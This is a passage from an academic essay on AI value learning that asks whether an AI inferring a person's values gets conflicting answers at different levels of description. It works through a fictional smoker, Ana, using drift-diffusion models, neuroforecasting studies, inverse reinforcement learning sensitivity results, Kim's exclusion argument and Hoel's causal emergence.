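Steiner compares the way people change their own preferences to water flowing downhill. The water may stop in a nearby lake, which stands for values that are still human but perhaps a little more consistent. Or it may run into the ocean, where many different people would end up with the same values and lose most of what made them distinctive. That loss is a good reason to avoid the ocean, but the comparison does not help us choose between Ana's two results, because both are nearby lakes.

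A defender could say that the AI should start at the intentional level, because asking Ana how she wants to be modelled already treats her as a person with wishes. This is reasonable, and Ana would probably agree on Sunday. But then Steiner's view favours one level before she has said anything.

The AI might also influence her answer. Kanwal and Tran, in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that AI systems increasingly shape what people endorse. If an AI often told Ana that her cravings showed who she really was, she might come to want it to model her that way. Steiner's caution about cases where models of a person disagree would help against extreme changes, but a gradual change might never trigger it.

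Steiner does not claim to have solved alignment. The problems he leaves open include how to find out people's higher-order preferences, how to turn these into changes in the AI's method, and how to compare preferences across models that describe the world in different terms. Ana can say that forgetting the gum should not count as a choice, but we cannot expect her to say which variables the AI should use to represent her memory.

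## Do the extracted values change with the level?

In the fictional example of Ana, the circuit level and the intentional level led to opposite conclusions about her craving. Researchers could test directly whether real methods also give conflicting results by reading one person's values at every level and comparing them, but they have mostly compared two methods at a time, often for other purposes. Two methods can conflict even when both fit the same choices exactly.

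### The same choices, different values

In a drift-diffusion model, noisy evidence moves a marker until it reaches one of two boundaries. Put the boundaries at +*a* and −*a*, start the marker at zero, and let the noise have a variance of one per second. The drift rate *v* stands for how much more the person values one option than the other. She picks the option she values more with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−2*av*)),

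and her mean decision time is (*a*/*v*) × tanh(*av*) seconds, where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent.

Suppose Ana is in a hurry when she chooses between gum and mints, so her boundaries are close together, with *a* = 0.5 and *v* = 1. She has more time when she chooses between an apple and a pear, with *a* = 1 and *v* = 0.5. The product *av* is the same in both cases, so she picks the gum over the mints 73% of the time, and the apple over the pear just as often. But she takes 0.23 seconds on average to choose between the sweets and 0.92 seconds to choose between the fruits.

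An AI that had only her choices would assign the same value difference to both pairs. With the process model, it would conclude that her preference for gum over mints is twice as strong as her preference for apples over pears. Both methods identify the same preferred item in each pair, so the AI would recommend the same snacks either way. The results would differ if the AI could get her only one of her two favourites and had to decide which mattered more to her.

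However, the factor of two depends on what we assume about the noise and the boundaries. If the evidence about fruit were twice as noisy and the boundaries for fruit were at +2 and −2, a drift rate of 1 would produce the same choices and decision times. Ana's preferences would then be equally strong. Behaviour cannot distinguish these possibilities, but recordings from the neurons that carry the evidence might.

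### An option with a head start

Now Ana chooses between a cigarette and gum. The boundary for the cigarette is at +1 and the one for the gum is at −1. Her drift rate is −0.2, which favours the gum, but her marker starts at +0.5. She picks the cigarette 67% of the time. If the marker had started at zero, she would have picked the cigarette 40% of the time.

An AI that saw only Ana's choices would conclude that she prefers cigarettes, while one that read her values from the drift rate would conclude that she prefers gum. This time the method changes the ranking of her preferences as well as their strengths. The head start matters most for quick decisions. She makes about 60% of her decisions within 0.72 seconds, and picks the cigarette in 83% of those. When she takes longer, she picks the gum 57% of the time.

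Some head starts seem to come from values, so it may be wrong to call the head start a habit and the drift her real preference. *An Overcomplete Approach to Fitting Drift-Diffusion Decision Models to Trial-By-Trial Data* describes an experiment in which 24 people rated how much they liked 432 foods, pieces of music and magazines. They then chose between items in blocks of nine, knowing in advance which two categories each block would draw on. *How prior preferences determine decision-making frames and biases in the human brain* reports that people had a default preference for the category they liked better on average. This default biased both their choices and their response times, and the two biases were weakly correlated across blocks (0.24). An AI that discarded this kind of bias would lose information about what people like.

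*Biased sequential sampling underlies the effects of time pressure and delay* reports a similar result for choices between selfish and generous options. Time pressure strengthened people's usual leanings and delay weakened them, as we would expect if the marker started nearer to the action each person generally prefers. A general preference for generosity is surely a value, even if it influences the choice before the person has looked at the options.

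Other head starts are unrelated to values. *Choice history biases subsequent evidence accumulation* found that most people's starting point shifted away from the response they had just given. One possible cause is a rebound in the motor cortex after a movement.

A biased start and a biased drift also have similar effects on choices, so a fitted model can report the two biases in opposite directions when neither is real. *A causal role for the right frontal eye fields in value comparison* notes that this may have happened in its own data. Ana's case has the same pattern, with a start that favours the cigarette and a drift that favours the gum. An AI that found this pattern in a few hundred of her choices should check that it is real before concluding that she secretly prefers gum.

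### What response times can reveal

Economists usually explain inconsistent choices by adding random noise to a fixed utility. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) point out that one then cannot infer anything about preferences from choices without making assumptions about the noise.

They give the example of a choice between a certain payment of 1 and a lottery ticket with a 1 in 20 chance of paying 20. The chooser's attitude to risk varies, so she picks the ticket 40% of the time. She may prefer the ticket by a lot when she picks it, but she never prefers the certain payment by much, so the ticket has a slightly higher utility on average. An AI that assumed symmetric noise would wrongly conclude that she prefers the certain payment.

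Response times can help because people usually decide faster when one option is much better. If *p* is the probability of choosing A, and *F*A(*t*) and *F*B(*t*) are the shares of A choices and B choices made by time *t*, then the person prefers A if

*p* × *F*A(*t*) ≥ (1 − *p*) × *F*B(*t*) for every *t*.

A must be at least as likely as B to have won by every deadline. The certain payment fails this test because only the ticket ever wins by a wide margin, so the fastest choices all favour the ticket. The method therefore yields no conclusion rather than a wrong one.

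If the noise is symmetric, response times can reveal preferences between options that the person has never compared. Suppose Ana is slow to pick a walk over gum but quick to pick a walk over mints. She then values the walk only a little more than the gum but much more than the mints, so she prefers gum to mints. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues work out which points in the two distributions of response times to compare, since means and medians can mislead.

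They also prove that their test always recovers the right preference from a drift-diffusion process that starts midway between the boundaries. Ana's process starts closer to the cigarette, and if we equate her preference with the drift, the test gets it wrong. By every deadline, she is more likely to have chosen the cigarette than the gum, so the test implies that she prefers the cigarette. A stricter test, which requires the cigarette to be the more likely choice at almost every moment, would be inconclusive, because the gum becomes more likely after 0.72 seconds. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge that impulsive tendencies are a complication.

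Even a correct result may not be what the AI needs. The test recovers a utility averaged over the noise, which may come from misperception or changing tastes. Averaging out misperception makes sense, but if Ana's taste for cigarettes is weak on Sunday and strong on Wednesday, the average counts her craving in proportion to its strength, and she might not accept that as a summary of what she wants.

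### Brain activity that forecasts a market

The brain activity of people in a scanner sometimes predicts the choices of large groups better than those people's own choices do. This may seem to show that the brain contains a more accurate record of value than behaviour does.

In *When Brain Beats Behavior*, Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson (2017) scanned 30 people while they decided whether to fund each of 36 documentary films on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Each participant had $5 to spend, and one randomly chosen decision counted. Half of the films later reached their funding goals.

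A model based on the participants' choices and ratings correctly forecast which films these would be 52.9% of the time, no better than chance. A model based on activity in selected brain regions was right 59.1% of the time. The useful signal came from the nucleus accumbens, a small region deep in the brain that responds to expected rewards. In a second study with different people and films, the behavioural model was right 55.8% of the time and the brain model 61.1%.

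The results reverse when the task is to predict the participants' own choices. Their ratings predicted these with 86.4% accuracy, compared with 57.8% for activity in the selected regions. Adding the brain data to the ratings did not improve the predictions. The comparison somewhat favors the ratings, because people gave them after the scan and may have adjusted them to match what they had chosen. Still, an AI would have learned much more about which films a participant liked by asking them than by reading these scans.

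Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025) offer an explanation in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*. They used brain data from 32 people who had considered the films and 33 who had watched online videos. They then asked 2,956 people online to choose between the same films, and 992 to say whether they would keep watching the same videos. In each experiment, they compared the quarter of the online group most like the scanned participants, in traits such as age and education, with the quarter least like them.

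| What people chose | Internet group | Strength of forecast from participants' choices | Strength of forecast from accumbens activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | most similar | 0.44* | 0.61* |
| Films | least similar | 0.28 | 0.64* |
| Videos | most similar | 0.07 | 0.47* |
| Videos | least similar | −0.19 | 0.51* |

The numbers are standardised regression coefficients, and asterisks mark the statistically significant ones. The participants' choices forecast the film choices of people like them, but not the film choices of people unlike them or the video choices of either group. Accumbens activity forecast both kinds of choice in both groups about equally well.

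Genevsky and colleagues suggest that the utility of an option for one person is the sum of a part that most people share and a part that is particular to her:

*U* = *V*shared + *V*individual.

They think that accumbens activity mostly reflects the shared part, and that later processing adds more of the individual part. In support of this, the participants' responses to the same films and videos were fairly similar in the accumbens but less similar in the medial prefrontal cortex, which combines different considerations.

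If this is right, accumbens activity forecasts the market well because it leaves out much of what is particular to each person's values. That is useful for a film producer but bad for an AI trying to read Ana's values. A picture of friends smoking on a terrace might appeal to most people and activate Ana's accumbens too, but the signal would miss her reasons for quitting.

Brain activity can also forecast outcomes that have little to do with values. Stallen, Borg and Knutson (2021), in *Brain Activity Foreshadows Stock Price Dynamics*, showed people charts of real but unnamed stocks and let them bet on whether each price would rise the next day. Activity in the anterior insula, a region linked to uncertainty and arousal, forecast when a price would change direction, though the participants' bets did not forecast price movements. The participants presumably wanted to win their bets, so this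 activity contained information that could have helped them and was not evidence of a different goal.

Studies closer to ordinary preferences find modest effects. Kislov, Shestakova and colleagues (2023), in *The prediction of market-level food choices by the neural valuation signal*, scanned 22 people while they looked at 78 dishes from a restaurant chain's new menu. Activity in the ventral striatum, which includes the accumbens, had a correlation of 0.28 with a year of sales, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation. A newer study, *Predicting entrepreneur fundraising success from focus group EEG data*, reports a higher correlation of 0.66 between a signal recorded from the scalp and the money that entrepreneurs raised, compared with 0.46 for viewers' own predictions. But the viewers were predicting whether a pitch would succeed, not saying whether they would invest in it, so this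 too is a comparison of forecasts.

### Wanting and liking

Research on addiction offers stronger evidence of conflict, because it concerns two signals in the same individual. In the 1980s, the dominant theory was that the chemical messenger dopamine produced the pleasure of food, sex and drugs. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* explains that this made it hard to see how a more sensitive dopamine system could cause addiction. If the theory were right, addicts with a more sensitive system would enjoy each dose more and might need less of the drug, which is not what happens.

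The neuroscientist Kent Berridge tested the idea by watching how rats reacted to tastes. Rats show pleasure at sugar with movements of the mouth and tongue. Rats that had lost most of their dopamine still made these movements, although they no longer sought food. Berridge and his colleague Terry Robinson therefore separated "liking", the pleasure of a reward, from "wanting", the pull of a reward or a reminder of it. They proposed that addictive drugs make the "wanting" system oversensitive without increasing "liking".

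Evidence from people supports the same separation. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* describes studies in which drugs that block dopamine, or diets that reduce its release, did not change people's ratings of pleasure from food, cocaine or heroin, but did reduce how much they said they wanted them.

When Ana sees the packet, her "wanting" signal may therefore be much higher for the cigarette than for the gum, even though she would enjoy both equally. An AI that read this signal would then rank the cigarette first, while one that read her "liking" signal would rank the two equally. Both signals are at the circuit level, so choosing that level doesn't settle which to use. Neither signal shows whether Ana endorses smoking, but the difference between them shows that a signal can drive behaviour without tracking even the pleasure that behaviour brings.

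The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls thinks such conflicts are exceptional. In *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala*, he argues that there is good evolutionary reason for each reward to have a single specification, which both makes an animal work for food and makes the food pleasant. In his view, "wanting" and "liking" diverge mainly when something interferes with the dopamine system, as addictive drugs do. If he is right, an AI could use either signal for most of Ana's preferences, but not for smoking, where she most needs the AI to get them right.

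### Actions that outlast their rewards

Psychologists also have a direct test, called outcome devaluation, of whether an action still depends on the value of its outcome. They train a rat to press a lever for food, then make the food unattractive, for example by pairing it with poison. They then give the rat the lever again, usually without delivering food, so that the rat cannot learn anything new about the result of pressing.

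*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* summarises Adams's classic result. Moderately trained rats press a lever for food less once the food has lost its value, but rats trained for much longer keep pressing. An observer who counted lever presses would conclude that the overtrained rats still valued the food, even though they would refuse it if offered it.

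This is the clearest case in which one reading is wrong, and we can see that without a theory of the brain. It also suggests a way to test Ana's head start. Suppose a medicine makes cigarettes taste foul for a month. If her marker still starts near the cigarette after she has smoked a few and hated them, the head start is a habit. If the marker's starting point moves back towards the middle, the head start reflected something she valued.

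But researchers have struggled to produce such habits in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to produce them by overtraining. Some apparent successes may be deliberate actions mistaken for habits. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) argues that experiments often fail to remove the value of the outcome. Someone who still wants the reward a little has a good reason to continue.

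Addictive substances do not always produce habits either. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats pressed a lever for alcohol in at least 100 training sessions. They still pressed much less in a test right after free access to alcohol than right after free access to sugar water. Over time, some rats became less sensitive to devaluation and others more sensitive.

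These results weaken the comparison between Ana and a well-trained rat. She has reached for thousands of cigarettes, but she may still do so because she wants their effects. The AI would need to test her before dismissing Wednesday's cigarette as a habit.

### A slightly wrong model of the chooser

An AI can infer values from behaviour only if it has a model of how values lead to behaviour, and each level of description supplies a different model. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning have studied whether two models that predict almost the same actions also yield almost the same values. Inverse reinforcement learning is a set of methods for inferring someone's reward function, or what they are trying to get, from a series of actions. These methods usually assume that people are noisily rational, meaning they choose better actions more often.

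Chan, Critch and Dragan tested this assumption in *Human irrationality* (2021). In one example, a simulated person on a grid goes to a nearby reward because she looks only a few steps ahead and never sees a better reward farther away. An AI that assumes noisy rationality concludes that the nearby reward is almost as good. Across their simulations, using the wrong model of the chooser harmed reward inference much more than differences between kinds of irrationality did. An AI might make the same mistake about Ana if she never thought about her old age when making Wednesday's decision.

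In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) showed that a small error in an AI's model of a person can, in the worst case, cause a large error in the reward function the AI infers. For any set of observed continuous actions, such as how hard someone pushes a joystick, they could construct a hypothetical person who differs from the AI's model by an arbitrarily small amount, but whose reward function the AI gets badly wrong. They changed the person's behaviour only at the exact actions the AI observes, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

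They also proved a more hopeful result. Let *θ* be the numbers that describe the true reward function and *θ'* the AI's estimate. Under certain assumptions, the expected error satisfies

*E*[|*θ'* − *θ*|²] ≤ (2/*c*) × *D*,

where *D* measures how far the model's predictions are from the person's behaviour, on average, and *c* is a positive constant. Halving *D* therefore halves the limit on the error. The main assumption is roughly that increasing the reward for an action never makes the person less inclined to take it. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should not turn her towards vanilla. Hong and colleagues found simple cases that violate this, but many common biases do not.

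To test the result on real people, the researchers had ten volunteers play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before moving far enough sideways. The AI had to infer where the pad was. Its estimate steadily improved as the researchers changed its model of the player from a near-perfect pilot to a copy of the real players.

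This is encouraging, but the AI had to learn only one number, and it knew that the player wanted to land. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) drops the assumption that only one reward function fits the data best. It also argues against measuring error by the numerical distance between two reward functions. Doubling every reward changes the numbers but leaves the person's preferences the same. Two sets of tiny rewards can also be close together and imply opposite preferences. The paper's measure runs from 0, when two reward functions rank all policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in reverse order.

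By this measure, an arbitrarily small mistake about how much someone discounts the future can cause an error of 0.5 or more. For example, suppose Ana values a reward tomorrow at 0.98 of the same reward today, but the AI assumes 0.99. The AI could add a pleasure worth 990 today and a pain worth 1,000 tomorrow to its account of what some action brings her. At 0.99, the two cancel out, so the addition does not affect its predictions of her behaviour. At 0.98, the pain counts for only 980, so the action appears to bring her a net gain of 10. Larger pleasures and pains would create larger errors.

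Small mistakes about how actions affect the world can be just as damaging. But some mistakes are harmless. If the AI is wrong only about how noisy Ana's choices are, it still ranks her preferences correctly.

Skalse and Abate also show that very different reward functions can produce almost identical behaviour. For example, someone with a very weak preference for gum behaves almost like someone with a very weak preference for mints. Confusing the two does little harm unless an AI acts on the mistake at a large scale.

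The two teams disagree mainly about which reward functions an AI should consider possible. If the AI already knows nearly everything about someone's goal, as in Lunar Lander, a small error in the model leads to a small error in the result. This isn't guaranteed if any reward function is possible. Skalse and Abate note that ruling out strange reward functions in advance might help, but the AI would have to be sure that it had not ruled out the true one. Ana probably has no pleasures that exactly cancel the next day's pains, but she has values that would look odd to someone who knew only her behaviour.

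Their later paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), cites earlier work on a mistake closer to Ana's case. An AI can be wrong about which options someone was choosing from, and this can sometimes be catastrophic. Ana forgot the gum, so it was not really an option for her. A cognitive model could account for her forgetting even if it predicted her choices no better than a model without memory.

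### Where the levels agree

Many preferences look much the same at every level. In the crowdfunding study, participants' ratings of how likeable the films were and their choices of which to fund had a correlation of 0.91 across films. In a drift-diffusion model that starts midway, the drift rate and the choices always favour the same option. Moderately trained rats stop working for food they no longer want. In such cases the levels can still differ on how strong a preference is, as they did for Ana's sweets and fruit, so an AI could rely on the rankings more readily than on a full utility function.

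Rankings conflict when something other than the expected outcome influences the choice, such as a head start, a drug that has altered the dopamine system, or a failure of memory. Almost everyone would agree that the overtrained rat does not value the poisoned food and that Ana did not reject gum she had forgotten. But with the craving, each reading reflects a real pull or a real plan, and more accurate measurement might only make the conflict clearer.

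Some of the agreement may also be an artefact, because researchers often use one reading to calibrate another. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad matched neurons to the monkeys' choices, and many drift-diffusion studies tie the drift rate to people's own ratings. The two readings are not independent in either case.

### One person, one set of options

An experiment could measure the disagreement between levels by reading the same person's values several times, each time from separate data. Suppose smokers who plan to quit each consider 40 items. Most are uncontroversial, such as snacks and songs, but some are tempting, such as cigarettes, and some serve the plan to quit. Choices alone would give a baseline ranking of the items, and each level would give another ranking.

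| Level | Data | What counts as the value |
|---|---|---|
| Biophysical | a detailed emulation of the participant's brain | what the emulated person writes down after long reflection |
| Circuit | recordings from value-related regions while she sees one item at a time | the signal, decoded with a model fitted to other people |
| Cognitive | choices and response times, with tests of what she remembers | the drift rate, with any head start estimated separately |
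| Intentional | conversations, plans and advance commitments over several weeks | the ranking that best explains what she says and plans |

Nobody can yet do what the first row describes with a person. Researchers could begin with an artificial network that has learned to pursue several goals, since they can copy it exactly and record all of its parts. The circuit row also has a problem, because even a decoder fitted to other people relies on their choices or ratings. Fitting the decoder only to uncontroversial items would at least keep disputed items out of the calibration.

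The researchers would have to take each reading twice, because two noisy measurements of the same thing can look like measurements of different things. If *r*xy is the correlation between the values from two levels, and *r*xx and *r*yy are the correlations of each level with its own repeat, then the correlation without measurement noise is about

*r*xy / √(*r*xx × *r*yy).

Suppose that the circuit and intentional readings correlate at 0.6. If each reading correlates at only 0.6 with its own repeat, the corrected correlation is 1, and there is no sign that the levels disagree. If each correlates at 0.9 with its repeat, the corrected correlation is 0.67, so the levels do differ. The researchers could also count how many of the 780 pairs of items change order between levels.

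Halfway through, they could let each participant eat one snack until she was tired of it. If a reading still ranked that snack highly, it would be measuring something other than the snack's current value to her. They could then compare the uncontroversial items with the tempting ones. Suppose the corrected correlations stayed near 1 for snacks and songs but fell sharply for cigarettes. The designers of a value-reading AI could then use whichever level was easiest to read for most of what people want, and would have to choose a level only for desires that people feel conflicted about.

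## Do higher-level descriptions capture causes that lower ones miss?

If the levels disagree mainly about desires that people feel torn over, the designers need a principled way to choose between them in those cases. One option is to read values at the level where the causes of choice lie, since people expect a value to guide what someone does. This would favour the ions if they alone cause Ana's choices, and a higher level if her wanting has some effect of its own. A pattern can help us predict an event without causing it, as a falling barometer helps us predict a storm, so Dennett's real patterns do not settle which level has the causes.

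### Kim's exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim gave the best-known argument that the physical level does all the causal work. Applied to Ana's craving, a simplified version runs as follows:

1. Her craving depends on her brain, so it cannot change unless something physical changes. But it is not identical to any one brain state, because many patterns of firing would count as the same craving.
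2. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. So some physical state of her brain was enough to make her arm move.
3. If that state was enough, nothing distinct that merely depends on it can also have caused the movement. Philosophers call this the exclusion principle.
4. So the craving did not move her arm.

This argument seems to favour the biophysical level, but it would rule out causes there too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* points out that it applies to anything that different physical states can realise. The atoms of an open ion channel can be arranged in many ways, so by the same reasoning the channel causes nothing either. Only the lowest level of physics would have causes, and that is far below the level most of Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop wanted to copy. Some philosophers conclude that the argument must be wrong, since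 biology is full of causes. Others think biologists also need to explain how their causes work.

Two common replies would make the levels equal. One is that a craving is identical to its physical basis, which contradicts the first step. The other is that the craving's causal powers are part of the powers of its basis. If Gus steps on Lilian's toe, for example, his foot hurts her and so does Gus, and neither cause excludes the other. If either reply is right, the causes of Ana's choices give the AI no reason to prefer one level. Supporters of higher levels need the stronger claim that a craving can be a cause when its exact neural basis is not.

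### The pigeon and the drug

The philosopher Stephen Yablo defended a claim of this kind with an example that *Proportionality* (2021) retells. A pigeon named Sophie has learned to peck at red targets and nothing else. Someone shows her a scarlet target, and she pecks. Yablo thinks she pecked because the target was red, not because it was scarlet. Sophie would also have pecked at crimson, so "scarlet" is too specific. "Red" is proportional to the effect, because it includes what mattered and nothing else. The exclusion principle implies instead that the target's being red was not a cause, since its being scarlet was enough to make her peck.

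*Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* (List and Menzies, 2009) turns this idea into a test. One property makes a difference to another if, in all relevantly similar situations, the second is present whenever the first is and absent whenever the first is absent.

Suppose a drug cures an illness at any regular dose of 150 mg or more, but not at lower doses, and a patient recovers after taking exactly 150 mg. "He took exactly 150 mg" fails the test because 200 mg would also have cured him. "He took more than 50 mg" fails because 100 mg would not have cured him. "He took at least 150 mg" passes. A description can therefore fail the test by being too fine or too coarse.

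### A desire and its neural basis

List and Menzies apply the test to recordings that Richard Andersen's team made from monkeys reaching for one of eight targets. A program that used average firing rates in one brain region predicted the target correctly 67.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. Many different sequences of spikes produce the same average rate. Suppose a monkey intends to reach for a piece of fruit, and one exact sequence of spikes realises that intention. If the sequence had been slightly different, the monkey would still have had the intention and reached. So the intention makes a difference to the action and the exact sequence does not, which is the opposite of what Kim's argument implies.

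Ana's craving seems to pass the same test. If one neuron had fired a millisecond later on Wednesday, she would still have craved the cigarette and reached for it, but she would have left the packet alone if she had not craved it.

According to List and Menzies, each of the monkey's intentions goes with its own pattern of average firing rates. That pattern is a circuit-level variable, and it passes the test as well as the intention does. The test therefore rules out spike-by-spike detail but does not distinguish between the circuit level and the levels above it, including the intentional level.

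A lower-level description can also pass when a higher-level one fails. If Sophie had learned to peck only at crimson, "crimson" would pass and "red" would fail. Likewise, if Ana's choice depends on proteins at her synapses that her neural firing does not reflect, the proteins pass and the firing fails. Both levels can pass when even a small change in the neural basis would remove the effect. List and Menzies conclude that the exclusion principle is true of some systems and false of others, so one has to check whether it holds for each system.

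Kim could reply that he meant causation as production, which he considered stronger than a fact about what would have happened otherwise. List and Menzies answer that nobody has explained what production is. If it only means reliably being sufficient for the effect, then a man's taking contraceptive pills produces his failure to get pregnant. Kim could say that the pills play no part in any process that keeps the man from getting pregnant, whereas neurons do move Ana's arm. But an AI trying to find out what would change Ana's choices needs to know what makes a difference to them, whatever production turns out to be.

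Nobody could remove Ana's craving and leave every neuron in her brain unchanged, so a causal test that required this would count every higher-level variable as having no effect before anyone ran an experiment. The philosopher James Woodward rejects this kind of test. *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (Woodward, 2011) argues that exclusion arguments rest on mistaken assumptions about what to hold fixed. *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems* (Woodward, 2022) adds that an intervention on a higher-level variable need not leave its lower-level basis unchanged. The dispute continues in *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience*, where Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024) develop what they consider the strongest exclusion argument that uses an account of causation like Woodward's, and then propose a way to overcome it.

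The test also depends on which situations count as relevantly similar, which is a harder problem for value reading. If we compare Wednesday evening with evenings on which Ana's neurons fired slightly differently, the craving passes the test and the exact firing pattern fails. If we compare it only with evenings on which she had no craving, both pass. *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation* (2021) objects that List and Menzies's account has an unexplained free parameter, because it departs from the standard theory of what "if it had been otherwise" means. List and Menzies follow Woodward in letting context and the customs of each science decide what to vary. That may be good enough for economists, but the AI's designers would then have to choose which situations to compare instead of which level to read.

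An AI with complete data could also list every firing pattern that would lead Ana to reach for the packet. The explanation "Her brain was in one of these states" passes the proportionality test, although it describes only neurons. So proportionality can show which fine-grained states to group together, but it doesn't show that the group is a desire.

### Effective information

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel and his colleagues tried to measure how much causal work each level does. Their theory of causal emergence, which they introduced in 2013, uses a quantity called effective information. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, explains how to calculate it. One imagines setting a system to each of its possible states equally often and looking at which state follows. The effective information is the number of bits that the starting state provides about the next one:

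*EI* = *H*(next state) − average *H*(next state, given the starting state),

where *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A switch that turns a bulb on and off has an effective information of 1 bit. A dial with 256 settings, each of which gives a different brightness, has 8 bits.

Effective information is lower if one state can lead to several others, or if several states lead to the same one. Grouping states lowers the maximum effective information because there are fewer states to set, but it can also remove some of the uncertainty about which state follows or came before. If it removes enough, the coarse description has more effective information than the fine one.

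Hoel's simplest example has eight states. Each of the first seven is equally likely to lead to any of those seven, and the eighth always leads to itself. We can think of the seven as firing patterns that all count as craving, and of the eighth as calm. If we set all eight equally often, each is equally likely to come next, which gives 3 bits of uncertainty. Starting from one of the seven leaves log₂ 7, or about 2.807 bits, while starting from the eighth leaves none. So

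*EI* = 3 − (7/8) × 2.807 = 0.544 bits.

Grouping the seven together gives a coarse system with two states, each of which always leads to itself. If we set the system to each state equally often, the effective information is 1 bit.

Hoel compares this to sending messages over a noisy line. A sender who uses every available signal makes many errors, and may get more information through by using only signals that the receiver can tell apart. Hoel thinks compression, which Ku's criterion rewards, doesn't capture this, because a compressed description can at best lose nothing, whereas the coarse description here seems to gain something.

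### The same interventions at both levels

The two calculations use different interventions, however. Setting eight fine states equally often means putting the system in the craving group seven times out of eight. The coarse calculation puts it there only half the time. If we give the two coarse states the weights that the fine ones imply, 7/8 and 1/8, the effective information is

(7/8) × log₂(8/7) + (1/8) × log₂ 8 = 0.169 + 0.375 = 0.544 bits,

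the same as before. We can also do the reverse by keeping all eight states and setting the eighth half the time.

| Description | How often we set each state | Effective information |
|---|---|---|
| eight fine states | 1/8 each | 0.54 bits |
| two coarse states | 7/8 and 1/8 | 0.54 bits |
| two coarse states | 1/2 each | 1 bit |
| eight fine states | 1/14 for each of the seven, 1/2 for the eighth | 1 bit |

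The whole gain in the example comes from the change of weights. The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, implies that grouping states can never increase the information one variable gives about another. So if both levels use the same interventions, no coarse description of any system can have more effective information than the fine one.

*Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) notes that Hoel's original theory of causal emergence uses interventions only to define effective information, not to group states. *A Law of Emergence* (2025) warns that a badly chosen intervention may reveal more about the probe than about the system. In that paper's method, someone must first choose how often each coarse state should occur. The method then spreads interventions as evenly as possible over the fine states. Setting each of these frequencies to one half would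 give the last row of the table.

Changing the measure would not avoid the choice of weights. In *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022), Renzo Comolatti and Hoel found that every measure they examined needs them. One can weight states by how often they actually occur, weight them all equally, or consider only small changes to the present state.

### Hoel's replies

Hoel answered the charge that experimenters impose the weights by arguing that nature also intervenes on systems, with its own regularities. Perhaps Ana's friends and habits put her in a state of craving about half the time, so that equal weights for the two coarse states would describe her life well. But the table shows that the fine description also reaches 1 bit under those weights. The coarse description is still worth using, but only because it is shorter, with two states instead of eight. The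 weights would also change if Ana spent a month away from her friends.

*Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) revises the theory partly in response to critics of equal weights, including Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Hoel still recommends equal weights at each level. He argues that if higher levels had to inherit their weights from lower ones, we would have to consider the number of atoms in a light switch and a bulb to measure how strongly the switch controls the bulb.

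He has a point, since people judge whether a switch works by comparing on with off, and whether craving matters by comparing having it with not having it. But this means that 0.54 bits and 1 bit are answers to different questions about the eight-state system, so comparing them does not show that the higher level has more causal power.

Under the revised theory, finding a gain no longer requires equal weights. A level's score is its determinism (how reliably each state leads to a particular next state) plus its specificity (how little the effects of different states overlap), minus 1. This score equals the effective information divided by its highest possible value, log₂ of the number of states.

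With equal weights, the eight-state system scores 0.544/3, or 0.18, and the two-state version scores 1. Weighting the two coarse states 7/8 and 1/8 lowers the coarse score to 0.54, which is still higher than 0.18. But the coarse states then provide the same 0.54 bits about the future as the fine states, and the score is higher because we divide those bits by 1 instead of 3. The higher score shows that the coarse description makes better use of the few states it has, but not that the fine description leaves out a cause.

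Hoel has also given up the idea that one level excludes the others. In his revised theory, one moves step by step from the finest description to coarser ones and credits each level with what it adds to the score. In one of his examples, the finest level contributes 0.14 of a total of 0.41, the coarsest 0.18, and the levels in between the rest. *Engineering Emergence* (2025) extends this to systems with many routes from fine to coarse. For a brain, dividing credit among synapses, circuits and thoughts seems more believable than giving it all to one level, but it is less useful to designers who have to pick one.

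Hoel accepts that causal emergence disappears if the finest level has no noise and no two of its states lead to the same next state. In a noiseless network of six logic gates, grouping still raises the effective information from 2.43 bits to 3, because different fine states have the same effects. Hoel thinks that if all the uncertainty in our causal models came from ignorance, it would vanish only in a model of the entire universe, where nobody is left outside to intervene. Ordinary neuroscience is far from having such a model, but Ku's AI has a model of the whole world, so it might find no gain at any higher level.

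### Causes that are not values

A causal test can still help an AI explain a particular choice, but the best level may change from one choice to the next. The exact firing pattern probably made no difference to whether Ana reached for the packet on Wednesday, so a description of her craving is detailed enough. To explain why she forgot the gum, the AI needs the cognitive level. If a change in her synapses determines what she does on some other evening, it needs the biophysical level.

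A single action can have causes at several levels. According to one response to Kim in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a belief explains why someone hailed a cab, while the physical details of her brain explain exactly how she did it. Similarly, Ana's craving might explain why she reached, while her neurons might explain why she bent her wrist as she did. An AI can explain different events at different levels, but it would have to combine what it found at all of them to build one utility function.

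A good causal variable also doesn't have to be a value. Suppose Ana reliably avoids cigarettes when she wears a nicotine patch and smokes when she doesn't. The concentration of nicotine in her blood would pass List and Menzies's test, but nobody would call it one of her values.

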